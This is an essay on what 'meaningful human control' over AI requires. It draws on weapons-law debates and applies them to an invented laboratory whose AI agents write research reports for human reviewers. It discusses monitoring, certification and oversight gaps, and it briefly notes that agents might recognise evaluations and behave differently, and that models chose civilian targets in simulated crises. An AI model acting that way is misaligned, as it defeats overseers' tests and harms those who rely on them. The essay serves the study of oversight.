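$$\neg P \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\; \neg B(P) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\; B(P)$$

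The boxed arrow means "if this were the case, then that would be the case". So if $P$ were false, the person would not believe it, and if $P$ were true, they would.

Their example is a Wimbledon final. You leave the room while Roger Federer is close to winning. Rain stops play and the broadcaster shows last year's final, which Federer also won. You come back, see a match point, turn off the television and conclude that Federer is this year's champion. Play then resumes and Federer does win. Your belief is true and you have good grounds for it, but you would have believed it even if Federer had lost, so you don't know it.

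Machines can go wrong in the same way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to have learned to separate wolves from huskies perfectly. It was tracking snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labeled a husky in snow as a wolf.

The flawed report in the invented laboratory has the same fault. Let $P$ be the claim that the new training method makes models more honest. The agents tested the model on examples it had already seen in training, so they could have reported success even if $P$ were false. The left-hand conditional therefore fails. It would still fail if the method later turned out to work, because the reviewer who believed the report would have been right by luck. Testing the model on examples it had never seen could fix this, but the reviewer has to choose the right check, and could spend three hours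 rereading the agents' summary without ever thinking of it.

The condition requires a system to track facts and also to change its behaviour when the relevant human reasons change. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't specify whose reasons those are. They could belong to operators, designers or lawmakers. As a result, a system can be under meaningful human control and still do wrong. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war, and it does what the commander wants, both conditions hold and the commander is guilty. Similarly, a laboratory could have complete control over a reckless research programme.

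A developer can also improve tracking by simplifying the environment. Self-driving cars that can't deal safely with cyclists might remain under control if cars and cyclists have separate lanes. A laboratory could restrict its agents to questions for which it has a reliable independent test, although this would leave out much of what it wants to know.

### Tracing

Under tracing, people can be responsible for an outcome because of something they did earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of the crash, but the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. With complex machines, it may trace back to somebody else. A pilot has a duty to check before take-off that the aircraft's systems will let the pilot do what they should, but has to rely on engineers and inspectors, and the designers must make the check reasonably easy.

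The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

The same person has to meet both tests, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven show how an organisation can fail even though nobody intends harm. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits well but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. Each group meets only one of the two tests.

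This could easily happen in a laboratory. The engineers who built the agents may know that the agents sometimes test a model on its own training data, and expect the reviewers to catch it. The reviewers may know that they answer for the reports, but believe the agents check for this automatically. A list of everyone's duties would look complete even though nobody was checking for the error. The condition is therefore meant to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent the error, as well as to identify who is to blame afterwards.

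The theory also gives a clear answer for State Z. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control doesn't require a person to decide just before each attack. Good preparation can be enough, but only if the system responds to the right reasons and facts once it is running, and does so "demonstrably and verifiably". A laboratory that wrote careful instructions and then never examined a report would have no way to demonstrate that its system responded this way.

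### Properties that engineers can build

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, tried to make the theory usable for engineers. They arrived at four properties through discussion across several disciplines, not through experiments, and illustrated them with self-driving cars and with software that scores job applicants' video interviews:

1. People have explicitly defined the situations in which the system may operate, with moral limits as well as technical ones, and the AI stays within them.
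2. The humans and the AI have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's abilities and limits.
3. The responsible people have the ability and the authority to control the system.
4. Explicit links connect the AI's actions to decisions by people who are aware of their responsibility.

The property about ability and authority comes with a rule from earlier research on human-machine systems:

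$$\text{ability} \;\geq\; \text{authority} \;\geq\; \text{responsibility}$$

People should have authority only over what they can control, and be responsible only for what they have authority over. A manager who has the final say on hiring but merely signs off on the software's recommendations has authority over hiring without the ability to control it.

The rule shows what is wrong in the invented laboratory. With the work shared equally, each reviewer has authority over 80 reports a week and is responsible for all of them. But each report takes three hours to read, so a reviewer can read fewer than seven in 20 hours. Telling the reviewers to be more conscientious wouldn't close that gap. The laboratory must either give them more time or make them responsible for fewer reports, which would move some of the responsibility to the manager who set the hours.

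The fourth property links decisions and outcomes in both directions. People should know when they make a decision that they are responsible for what follows, and anyone who later investigates an outcome should be able to find the decisions that led to it. The laboratory's records contain the reviewer's signature but not the manager's decision about hours, so an investigator would find only part of the cause. Elish's moral crumple zone tends to occur when records leave out decisions like the manager's.

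Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues think that a system completely lacking any one of the four properties is not under meaningful human control. But having all four doesn't guarantee such control, and each is a matter of degree. They think that determining how much is enough in a particular setting requires studying it in detail.

Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, describes earlier work on automated driving that scored the tracing condition numerically by assessing how far each person involved could exert control. Calvert's own framework covers people close to the machine, such as a driver, and people further away, such as designers and regulators. It also requires backups in case control fails. Calvert finds tracking harder to capture, because somebody has to define the relevant human reasons separately for each system. In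 research, too, a laboratory could more easily record who understood an experiment than whether the agents had responded to the right considerations.

### A strict default with exceptions

In a 2019 article published by ESIL, Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini called the requirement an "empty box" and tried to give it content. They begin with the purposes of human control. A person should act as a fail-safe when the weapon malfunctions, make it possible to hold somebody accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives. The first two purposes apply directly to research.

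They argue that earlier definitions failed because each applied one formula to every weapon. The Dutch government's approach, which located control in the planning of an attack, was too permissive for weapons that search an area for targets, because the situation can change after launch. A rule that people must approve every shot would be too strict for a system that intercepts incoming rockets. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore use five levels of control, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

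1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests several targets and a person chooses.
3. A program selects the target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks, while a person supervises and can abort.
5. A program selects and attacks with no further human involvement.

Levels 1 and 2 are the default. States could agree on exceptions as if-then rules based on the mission, where it takes place and how the system works. A purely defensive system such as Israel's Iron Dome might operate at level 4. Weapons that learn from experience or operate in a swarm are harder to predict, which favours the stricter levels. States might also have to tell one another which exceptions they were using and why.

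This approach deals with part of the American objection. According to Zamani, the United States complained that no "one-size-fits-all" level of human judgement suits every context. Amoroso and Tamburrini agree, but unlike the United States, they place the burden of proof on anyone who wants less human involvement.

In research, a reviewer who receives one finished conclusion and approves it is at level 3. At level 2, the agents present the data with several possible explanations, and the reviewer chooses among them or asks for another experiment. A laboratory could make level 2 the default for any result that will influence how it trains its next model. It could make an exception for a routine repetition of a known experiment if an automatic check on new data confirms the result and no other work depends on it. A written list of these exceptions would let outsiders see how much of the research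 people don't examine closely.

### The use of imprecision, and a floor under it

Crootof offers a different defense, that the phrase's imprecision is useful. International law depends on agreement between states, which often find it easier to accept a general principle first and argue about its content later. For example, they agreed that everyone has a right to life while disagreeing about abortion and capital punishment. A flexible term can also cover technology that its drafters did not foresee.

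Weapons law already works like this. It prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature and weapons that cause "unnecessary suffering". Both rules are clear in extreme cases and leave room for honest disagreement in between. When campaigners argued that anti-personnel landmines were inherently indiscriminate, for example, the United States replied that this wasn't true of "smart" mines that deactivate themselves. Crootof expects "meaningful human control" to acquire a more definite meaning in the same way, as states apply it to particular weapons.

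The argument about agreement is weak for a single company writing its own rules, since the company has nobody to persuade, but stronger for a standard that several companies or governments would share. The argument about adaptability applies in both cases. A rule requiring three hours of reading per report might be obsolete within a year if the agents began writing reports that were ten times as long or much easier to check.

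Crootof supports the phrase on the condition that no one interprets "meaningful human control" in a way that weakens the protections the law of war already provides: distinguishing civilians from combatants, avoiding disproportionate harm, and taking feasible precautions. She calls this condition an interpretive floor, and it can sometimes count against adding more human control. She compares a precision-guided missile with a bomber that has a human pilot. The bomber may involve more human control, but the missile may endanger fewer people on both sides. A definition that required the bomber for the sake of control would fall below the floor.

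AI research has no law of war to serve as the floor, but it has some protections that more human control shouldn't be allowed to weaken. Four seem like good candidates:

- Researchers test a model on data that they kept out of its training.
- Reports include the failed experiments as well as the successful ones.
- The records are complete enough for someone else to repeat the work.
- Automatic safeguards that stop dangerous actions by agents stay switched on.

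The last of these matters most in practice. Anthropic's automatic screening makes more than a billion decisions a month about what its agents may do. If a rule required a person to make each decision instead, the company would have to stop most of the work or hire people to click through requests rapidly. The floor would rule out the second option, which would increase the number of human decisions but probably make the research less safe.

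This floor would be harder to establish than Crootof's. The law of war binds states whatever they think of the phrase, but a regulator or a group of laboratories would first have to write and agree to these research rules. Like Crootof's, this floor doesn't set a minimum amount of human control. Roff and Moyes's exclusion of the unthinking button-presser partly sets that minimum, and the shared conditions have to set the rest.

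### What the conditions require of the laboratory

The table below applies the conditions to the invented laboratory. It gives tracking its own row because none of the four lists states it directly.

| Shared condition | Requirement for the laboratory | Nominal review that would fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The reviewer has the code, the raw data and the logs of every run, including failed ones | The reviewer sees only the agents' summary and best graph |
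| Judgement | The reviewer has three hours for each report that other work will rely on | The reviewer has 15 minutes, or signs without reading |
| Power to intervene | The reviewer can halt any work that depends on the report, including training, without a manager's permission | The reviewer can reject the report, but other teams are already using the result |
| A dependable system | Agents work only on kinds of task for which the laboratory has measured their error rate | The laboratory trusts the agents because nobody has noticed a serious mistake |
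| Tracking | Somebody runs a check that would have come out differently if the conclusion were false | The agents repeat the original test and get the same answer |
| Accountability and tracing | A named person can explain the result and its limits, and knows that they answer for it | The form has a name on it, but that person would have to ask the agent |

The laboratory as described fails the judgement row for 220 of its 240 weekly reports, and almost certainly fails the last row for those reports too. It may pass the information row, since its reviewers have access to the code and data, although access helps little if they have no time to use it. The reviewers have only partial power to intervene, because they can stop a line of work but may not be able to stop other teams from using its results.

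Meeting the conditions would be expensive, but perhaps less so than it first appears. Carefully reading all 240 reports would take 36 reviewers. But if other work will rely on only 60 of them, the laboratory could file the other 180 unsigned and forbid anyone to use them until a reviewer has read them. Reading the 60 would take 180 hours a week, or nine reviewers instead of the current three. If the laboratory refused to hire anyone, it could comply by using only 20 results a week. In each case the conditions tie the speed of the research to the amount of review, which the announcement of "meaningful human control" alone did not do.

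The table also gives an outsider something to ask about. A regulator could request the number of hours, the list of people with the power to halt training, or the error rates for each kind of task. (Whether a named person really understands a result is harder to establish and needs a test of its own.)

### Disputes about "sufficient"

Crootof concedes that lists of conditions shift the dispute to the meaning of words such as "sufficient". A laboratory could accept every row of the table and still claim that 15 minutes is sufficient.

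This is true, but the new argument is easier to settle because people can ask what the information or time has to be sufficient for. Horowitz and Scharre could answer that for weapons by referring to the lawfulness of the attack. For research, the natural answer is that the reviewer must be able to tell whether the result is sound enough for its intended use. Evidence can then count for or against the claim that 15 minutes is sufficient. For example, reviewers with more time might find serious errors that reviewers with 15 minutes missed. It is much harder to imagine evidence about whether 15 minutes is "meaningful" when nobody has said what the review is for.

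The lists also reduce the ambiguity that separates States X, Y and Z. The completed table specifies that the person is a reviewer, the unit of work is a report, and the time is before anyone relies on it. Two honest inspectors would then look at the same thing, though they might still disagree about the threshold. That room for disagreement is a bigger problem when the inspectors aren't honest or the laboratory inspects itself, because all six conditions have flexible wording that can be interpreted generously.

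### When the reasons don't settle the matter

Kozlovski raises a deeper problem for the Delft theory. Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons, which seems to assume that those reasons determine an answer. Kozlovski thinks they often don't, and calls this *reasons underdetermination*. In a well-known example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, someone has to choose between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. It may be that neither career is better, but it would be odd to call them exactly equal in value, as if the person might as well toss a coin.

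The obvious repairs don't remove the problem. A designer could have the system consider only good reasons, but good reasons often fail to settle the matter. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' moral limits narrow the range of situations, but hard choices remain within those limits. A third proposal ranks reasons by how directly they influence the system's behaviour, which requires a common scale. Kozlovski imagines an officer deciding how to respond to a mutiny over unpaid wages, and a program that calculates the best punishment by assigning precise weights to justice, deterrence and reconciliation. Those weights would be made up, and more computing power wouldn't resolve the officer's difficulty.

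Tracing is also weaker when a system doesn't explain why one reason outweighs another. Suppose a meal planner recommends a banana over a pear "because of its creaminess". That is a reason for the banana, but it doesn't explain why creaminess should count for more than the pear's sweetness. If a system recommends one patient over another for an organ transplant with this kind of explanation, the doctor can't properly answer for the decision.

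For research, it helps to separate whether a result is real from what to do about it. Reasons usually do settle the first question, such as whether the agents tested a model on its own training data or whether an effect holds up on new examples. Most of the translation table concerns questions like these, and Kozlovski's objection barely applies to them. The objection applies fully to a choice between two training methods when one produces a model that admits ignorance more often and the other produces a model that follows instructions more reliably. Careful researchers could know all the facts and still choose differently. If the agents choose, nobody can show that they tracked the relevant reasons, because those reasons permitted either choice.

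Kozlovski leaves the solution to future work but mentions some possibilities. People could decide on a more exact criterion. Or, as the philosopher Ruth Chang suggests, a person could commit to one option and so create a reason for it. Others have proposed that systems should make no recommendation in such cases, but Kozlovski worries that this would make them much less useful if the cases are common. Withholding a recommendation seems less of a problem in research than in an emergency, because the agents can develop both options and leave the choice to a person, as at Amoroso and Tamburrini's level 2.

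The person still has to find out that there was a choice, and a finished report may mention none of the many small decisions that agents make in an experiment. The laboratory would therefore have to add to its table a requirement that each report list the decisions on which competent researchers could reasonably differ, with the main arguments for each option. It might also have the agents leave out their own preference, since Kozlovski warns that people who can't see a clearly better option may accept the one the system recommends.

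## The case for replacing the phrase

If the written conditions mostly determine what oversight requires, a laboratory could adopt them and drop the phrase. Several writers want something like this. They share the worry about people approving what they haven't understood, but think "meaningful human control" is the wrong name for the remedy. A new name is an improvement only if it avoids undefined adjectives. Many replacements introduce another one, so people argue about "appropriate" or "effective" instead of "meaningful".

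The noun "control" has problems too. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even long discussions of losing control of AI often leave the word undefined. Their own definition is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This need not involve steering a machine, but it requires enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. The invented laboratory has 60 hours of review a week for work that could need 720, so by this definition it may lack control, whichever adjective is used.

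### Certification in place of control

In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), M. L. Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, calls "meaningful human control" "ill-defined" and possibly a red herring. A person who launches a weapon or watches it until impact may be overloaded just when they are supposed to be in control. Cummings proposes "meaningful human certification" instead, and uses two military accidents to argue for it.

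On 14 April 1994, American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but the controller who was talking to the fighters didn't know this. One government investigation found 130 human errors behind the accident. The pilots were fully in the loop, but they had little time and bad information. Cummings doesn't conclude that a machine should have decided, because image recognition in 2019 could fail on something as simple as a bus lying on its side.

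The other accident happened in May 1999, during NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. A satellite-guided American bomb hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The CIA had provided the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the review process missed the mistake. For fixed, well-mapped targets like this one, Cummings thinks that a Tomahawk cruise missile is more accurate than a pilot, and that the most meaningful human control comes when a senior official approves the target.

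Certification therefore has two layers:

- **The strategic layer.** People decide beforehand which targets are legitimate and under what conditions, and they answer for that decision.
- **The design layer.** The manufacturer and the military buyer prove through rigorous testing that the weapon performs better than people would in similar circumstances.

The Tomahawk passes at the design layer against fixed targets, but Cummings thought no weapon relying on machine learning could pass against moving targets. Cummings would also end the policy that protects American weapon makers from liability for battlefield accidents.

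The embassy case is a problem for this proposal because the error was in the strategic layer, where people had time and specialist help. Cummings concedes that mistakes happen there but says it is at least clear who is accountable. Certification moves human judgment to a stage where people have time to think, but they can still be wrong. If a laboratory's researchers approved a bad test at the outset, every experiment that used it would inherit the mistake.

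For a research agent, the strategic layer would be a list of the questions agents may investigate, the tests a result must pass, and the uses the laboratory may make of it. The design layer would need an error rate for each kind of task, and the rate for human researchers on the same tasks. Suppose careful checking finds serious errors in 5% of human reports. The laboratory draws $n$ agent reports at random, checks them equally carefully, and finds no serious errors. It can then rule out an error rate of 5% or more, with the usual 95% confidence, if

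$$(1-0.05)^n < 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n \geq 59$$

At three hours each, 59 careful readings take 177 hours, or nearly three weeks of the laboratory's entire review time, and that is the minimum. Agents with a true error rate of 2% would have only a 30% chance of getting through 59 reports without an error, so a test that good agents could reliably pass would have to be much larger. The laboratory would have to repeat it for each kind of task, and again whenever it changed the underlying model. Agents might also recognise the test and behave differently at work. Meta's safety policy, as Chin and colleagues summarise it, lists awareness of being evaluated among the capabilities that could contribute to a loss of control.

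Cummings's proposal keeps "meaningful" in its name, but the standard it applies is "better than humans". That is much easier to check, once somebody has decided which humans to compare against and how much time they get. Agents might beat reviewers who have 15 minutes but lose to reviewers who have three hours. The comparison also ignores how many reports are produced. If people wrote 30 reports a week with serious errors in 5% of them, the laboratory would get an average of 1.5 flawed reports a week. Agents with an error rate of 4% would pass the test, but if they wrote 240 reports a week, nearly ten would be flawed. A certificate for research agents should probably limit both the error rate and the number of errors in work that gets used.

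### Before the failure or after it

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, object that regulations and standards use "control" and "oversight" without distinguishing them. They separate the two mainly by timing. Control happens before or during a system's operation and prevents failures. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy and management, and it detects failures, remedies them or gives people a reason to avoid the next one. Oversight can also prevent a failure if somebody notices the problem early, but only if they have some control with which to stop it. (The oversight gap that Chan and colleagues describe covers both.)

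This separation shows how little "a researcher reviews the results" conveys. The table applies the separation to the invented laboratory's flawed report, which recommends a training method on the basis of a bad test.

| When the researcher reviews the result | What the researcher can do | What this amounts to | Effect if the researcher spots the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone uses it | Withhold it | Control | The laboratory never trains a model with the method |
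| After training, before release | Have the model retrained | Oversight that remedies | The laboratory loses a training run |
| After release | Report the mistake and change the procedure | Oversight that informs | The next model may be better, but this one is already in use |
| At any time, without power to reject it | Sign | Neither, in practice | None |

The sentence is compatible with all four rows, and the laboratory could be in different rows for different reports. For 220 of the 240 reports, it has oversight at best, because nobody examines them unless something goes wrong later. Its signatures look like control because they come before use.

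Sometimes a person can't usefully supervise a system in real time. A car's fuel injection, for example, happens too fast. Manheim and Homewood give code written by language models as another example, because even a program's own developers often don't understand what a change to it will do. Software tests and formal proofs can still constrain the code. So where AI writes most of a company's code, control has to come mainly from checks that people set up beforehand, and requiring an engineer to watch the changes would add little.

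Manheim and Homewood would make developers document what each method of supervision is, when it operates, which risks it addresses, what the person does, what conditions it depends on, how it can fail, and when somebody will review it. If the invented laboratory answered honestly, it would write under "conditions" that a proper check takes three hours and under "how it can fail" that reviewers have 15 minutes, which would contradict its announcement. They also grade developers on a five-level scale. At the lowest level, where a team hasn't defined its risks or measured anything, they would treat any controls as "safety-washing".

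Where nothing better is available, they suggest a simple measure:

$$\text{coverage} \times \text{detection} \times \text{remediation}$$

Suppose a careful reading detects 80% of serious errors and the laboratory corrects 90% of those detected. If the reviewers read 20 reports at random and approve the others unread, the laboratory corrects $\tfrac{1}{12} \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.06$, or 6%, of the errors. If they instead spend 15 minutes on every report, coverage rises to 1, and they do better as long as a quick look detects more than about 7% of errors. That threshold is low, so dividing the week evenly looks better than it did before. However, the measure counts all errors equally, and a quick look would tend to miss the subtle ones.

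Manheim and Homewood still use the adjective, asking for "meaningful" oversight throughout and for "sufficient" understanding. But they require the developer to show that a particular method is enough for a particular risk, and they accept that sometimes no available method will be. Their distinction between control and oversight also doesn't depend on the word "meaningful". They acknowledge a weakness in this distinction, which is that it depends on how people define the system. A factory's quality inspector exercises control if managers treat the inspector as part of the production line, and oversight if they treat inspection as a separate system. A laboratory could relabel its reviewers in the same way.

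### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The American alternative comes from the Department of Defense's November 2012 directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. Its central sentence requires designers to make sure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The department revised the directive in January 2023, and an official quoted in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) called the revision "a clarification, not a major change".

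"Judgment" suits research better than "control" because a reviewer can't steer a finished experiment but must judge whether its conclusion is right. The sentence is about design, though, so a designer could comply by allowing for judgment that nobody exercises. The rules on training and interfaces, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) still lists, partly make up for this. The directive applies only to weapon systems, so a laboratory that borrowed the phrase would get the adjective without these rules.

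Replacing "meaningful" with "appropriate" still leaves the key adjective undefined. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the allied wordings. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", and NATO also uses "appropriate". A wider British policy refers to meaningful human control "through context-appropriate human involvement", which explains one undefined adjective with another. Jovana Davidovic, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, criticises both the American phrase and "meaningful human control". According to the institute's summary, she argues that both are vague and that policy needs a clear classification of the purposes, types and targets of human involvement.

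The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update it, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days and requires a review every year after that, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego quotes the memorandum as aiming to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to the Defense Secretary, Gallego (2026) warned that a revision could compress testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. The deadline passed in early September, but no revised text seems to have become public by early December. The Pentagon could change what the directive's central sentence requires without changing its wording, by rewriting the testing and training rules around it.

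### What the operator would have done

One alternative came from AI safety research and is older than most of the weapons proposals. In 2015 Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, won a $50,000 grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023) records the project.

Christiano took "meaningful human control" to mean that each decision ultimately reflects the operator's wishes, while the AI merely provides capabilities and advice. He thought this would become "increasingly limiting and expensive" as AI improved. A system that pursued a goal without any oversight would avoid this problem, but it would be dangerous if the goal was wrong or incomplete. Christiano proposed a middle option, in which the system's behaviour depends on what the operator would have done if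 involved.

The argument about the time evaluation takes is strong. In an interview, *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016), Christiano pointed out that a good evaluation might take several hours for a decision that the machine made in one second. If each evaluation took three hours and the machine made one decision a second, an hour of its work would need 10,800 hours of evaluation, which is more than five years of full-time work for one person. Christiano therefore wanted people to evaluate only the decisions where their feedback would most reduce uncertainty.

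The proposal named two difficulties. The system might predict the operator wrongly, and the operator might be unable to judge matters too complex to reason about unaided. In research the second is worse, because even a perfect prediction could be useless. A reviewer with 15 minutes would probably have approved the flawed report on the training method, whereas a reviewer with three hours might have asked for a test on new examples. The phrase "what the operator would have done" doesn't specify which reviewer the system should imitate. Christiano writes in his summary that the operator must be able to provide "meaningful oversight" in such cases, so the proposal removes "meaningful" from its main idea but still uses it to define a competent operator. Responsibility is also a problem, because if a system only predicts that someone would sign a report, nobody has signed it.

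By September 2016 Christiano had moved on to ways for people to use AI systems to evaluate more capable ones, which would help to train the next generation. He told Kumar that eventually "it's effectively just one machine evaluating another machine's behavior". A March 2017 newsletter from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2017) listed Christiano's directions for AI control as reliability and robustness, reward learning, and deliberation and amplification. The name "counterfactual oversight" was not on the list, but helping people judge work beyond their unaided ability was still an active concern.

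A recent military proposal faces the same question about the absent operator. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) keeps the word "meaningful" but replaces "control" with "command". A commander sets the purpose and limits of a mission, and the machine works out how to carry it out. In the paper's fictional example, a driverless vehicle evacuating a wounded soldier must notify the commander of any detour that would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message, but it is out of radio contact, so it proceeds on its own interpretation of what the commander wanted.

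The 5% limit is far more exact than "meaningful", and a laboratory could copy it. Its agents might have to stop and ask before they change the test data or leave failed runs out of a report. A wounded soldier can't wait for the radio to work, but most experiments can wait for an answer, so research agents would rarely need to guess.

### Deliberation as a precondition

Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute writes about a situation that is sometimes closer to the reviewer's than the use of weapons is. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examines language models that suggest plans to commanders. Nobody has fired anything at that stage, so the power to abort an attack matters less than whether the commander thinks about the suggestion. Drinkall calls this "meaningful human deliberation". The operator must be able to critically assess and compare the suggested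 plans, with enough time and an awareness of the system's limitations. Drinkall presents such deliberation as a prerequisite for meaningful human control, so the term adds to the phrase without replacing it.

Drinkall expects three things to erode deliberation: people trust automated suggestions too readily, models are good at producing fluent justifications, and faster planning leaves less time to question them. All three seem likely in a laboratory where agents write the reports, though the paper doesn't measure them. It does test for limitations that operators would need to know about, by running three models through 90 simulated crises. All three models chose civilian targets in some runs, with Llama 3.1 averaging 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaging 0.90. Newer models have replaced these, but the same kind of test could be used on research agents. If a reviewer knew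 that one agent tested models on their own training data four times as often as another, they would know to check that agent's work for this error first.

The definition still has "meaningful" in its name and does not specify how much time is "sufficient". It improves on the phrase "meaningful human control" mainly because it requires a comparison. In a laboratory, this would be the choice between explanations at Amoroso and Tamburrini's level 2.

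### The value of a familiar phrase

The remaining argument for the old wording is political. Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace group, observes in *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* that much of the discussion at the United Nations since 2014 has focused on "meaningful human control". Many governments and campaigners already support the phrase, and it still attracts new advocates. Major Jason DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (July 2026) argued that the US Defense Department should adopt meaningful human control of AI, even though the department prefers a different phrase. A negotiator who proposed a maximum error rate instead would have to build support from the beginning.

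This is a real advantage, but it may not depend on the words "meaningful human control". Hepworth and colleagues report that the United Nations expert group has now moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the two rival phrases and adds a flexible adjective. Diplomats could evidently give up the familiar wording as long as its replacement was equally loose. Exact standards also lack support because the companies affected would oppose them under any name. Cummings's proposal would expose weapon makers to liability, and a certified laboratory would have to reveal how often its agents are wrong.

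A law could use "meaningful human control" as a heading and list the exact duties underneath: who must check a result, before what use, and with what evidence that the check works. Supporters of the phrase could then vote for the heading, and inspectors could enforce the duties. But lawmakers might agree on the heading and never write the duties, which is roughly what has happened with autonomous weapons. A regulator could reduce that risk by barring a laboratory from claiming "meaningful human control" until it has filed the details, including any comprehension audits of its staff.

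## Do vague standards of human control tighten or loosen in use?

Defenders of "meaningful human control" expect the phrase to gain a more precise meaning as people apply it, as "unnecessary suffering" gradually did in weapons law. Critics expect it to loosen until it describes whatever organisations already do. Governments have argued over human control of weapons since 2014, and their talks mostly support the critics. European regulators and courts have had to decide when a person is really involved in a decision that a computer produces, and their experience with data protection law mostly supports the defenders. The difference seems to depend less on the wording than on who decides whether somebody has met the standard.

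### Twelve years of weapons talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they agreed in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings, and the first took place in May 2014. A formal Group of Governmental Experts took over in 2017. In 2019 the member states endorsed eleven guiding principles, including one that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. The principles didn't specify how much control this requires.

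Serious drafting began after 2023, when the members asked the group for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). States could therefore write a text without deciding whether it would become a treaty. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept a running draft and revised it between sessions. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" but stated that nothing had reached consensus until everything had. States had still not settled whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages a target, a basic question the chair put to delegations in a 2025 consultation described in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

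Even so, the draft had become much more specific. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21 (한겨레21), describes a distinction that Pakistan proposed in September 2025. *Human judgement* means answering questions such as whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. *Human control* means being able to act on the answers by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its target. Defenders of vague standards predict that the standards will become more specific in this way.

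Most of it came out again in the group's last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Hankyoreh 21 compared the draft of 5 June with the final report and found that states had deleted:

- a requirement that states be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain how a weapon operates;
- a ban on using a weapon when its effects can't be anticipated and limited as the law of war requires;
- a rule that a weapon in operation may not substantially change its targets or mission without a person's action or approval;
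- a review of the weapon's legality after any modification that affects how it finds and attacks targets;
- a limit on how many attacks it may carry out by itself.

Some states rejected fairly technical terms for being unclear, yet accepted "control" and "judgement", which are no clearer. Russia, India and Israel said the meaning of words like "traceability" and "explainability" was unclear. The next day a representative of the University of Nottingham offered definitions, describing traceability, for example, as recording, preserving and reconstructing a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour. States deleted the words anyway. Israel also objected to the clause on anticipating effects because, in its view, the law requires only a reasonable assessment based on the information available before an attack. The United States called the clause redundant. Austria answered that it had been in the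 draft for a long time without anyone objecting.

*US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that the deletions included a requirement for human review before an attack on a target selected by AI. The Post's anonymous sources said that American and Russian diplomats, each side with about ten legal experts, rewrote much of the text in the final 15 hours, and that smaller delegations couldn't keep up. One source called it "a death of a thousand cuts". The Post also noted that the deleted clauses resembled rules in the Pentagon's own 2023 directive. If so, the United States could accept the substance of some of these rules at home, where it can change them, but not in a text that other states might hold it to.

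The states also disagreed about word order. The June draft required "human judgement and control", and some delegations wanted "control and human judgement". Portugal and Pakistan were among those who preferred the first version, because the second could leave the control to a machine. Human Rights Watch (2026) likewise asked for "human" to be linked to both nouns. The final report uses "control and human judgement". Just before its adoption, according to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said for the record that this language sets no new legal standard and doesn't require "constant direct human control". A few days later, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said that human control was important but that states should decide its "specific forms and methods". That is close to the critics' prediction that everyone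 would endorse the words and keep their own practice.

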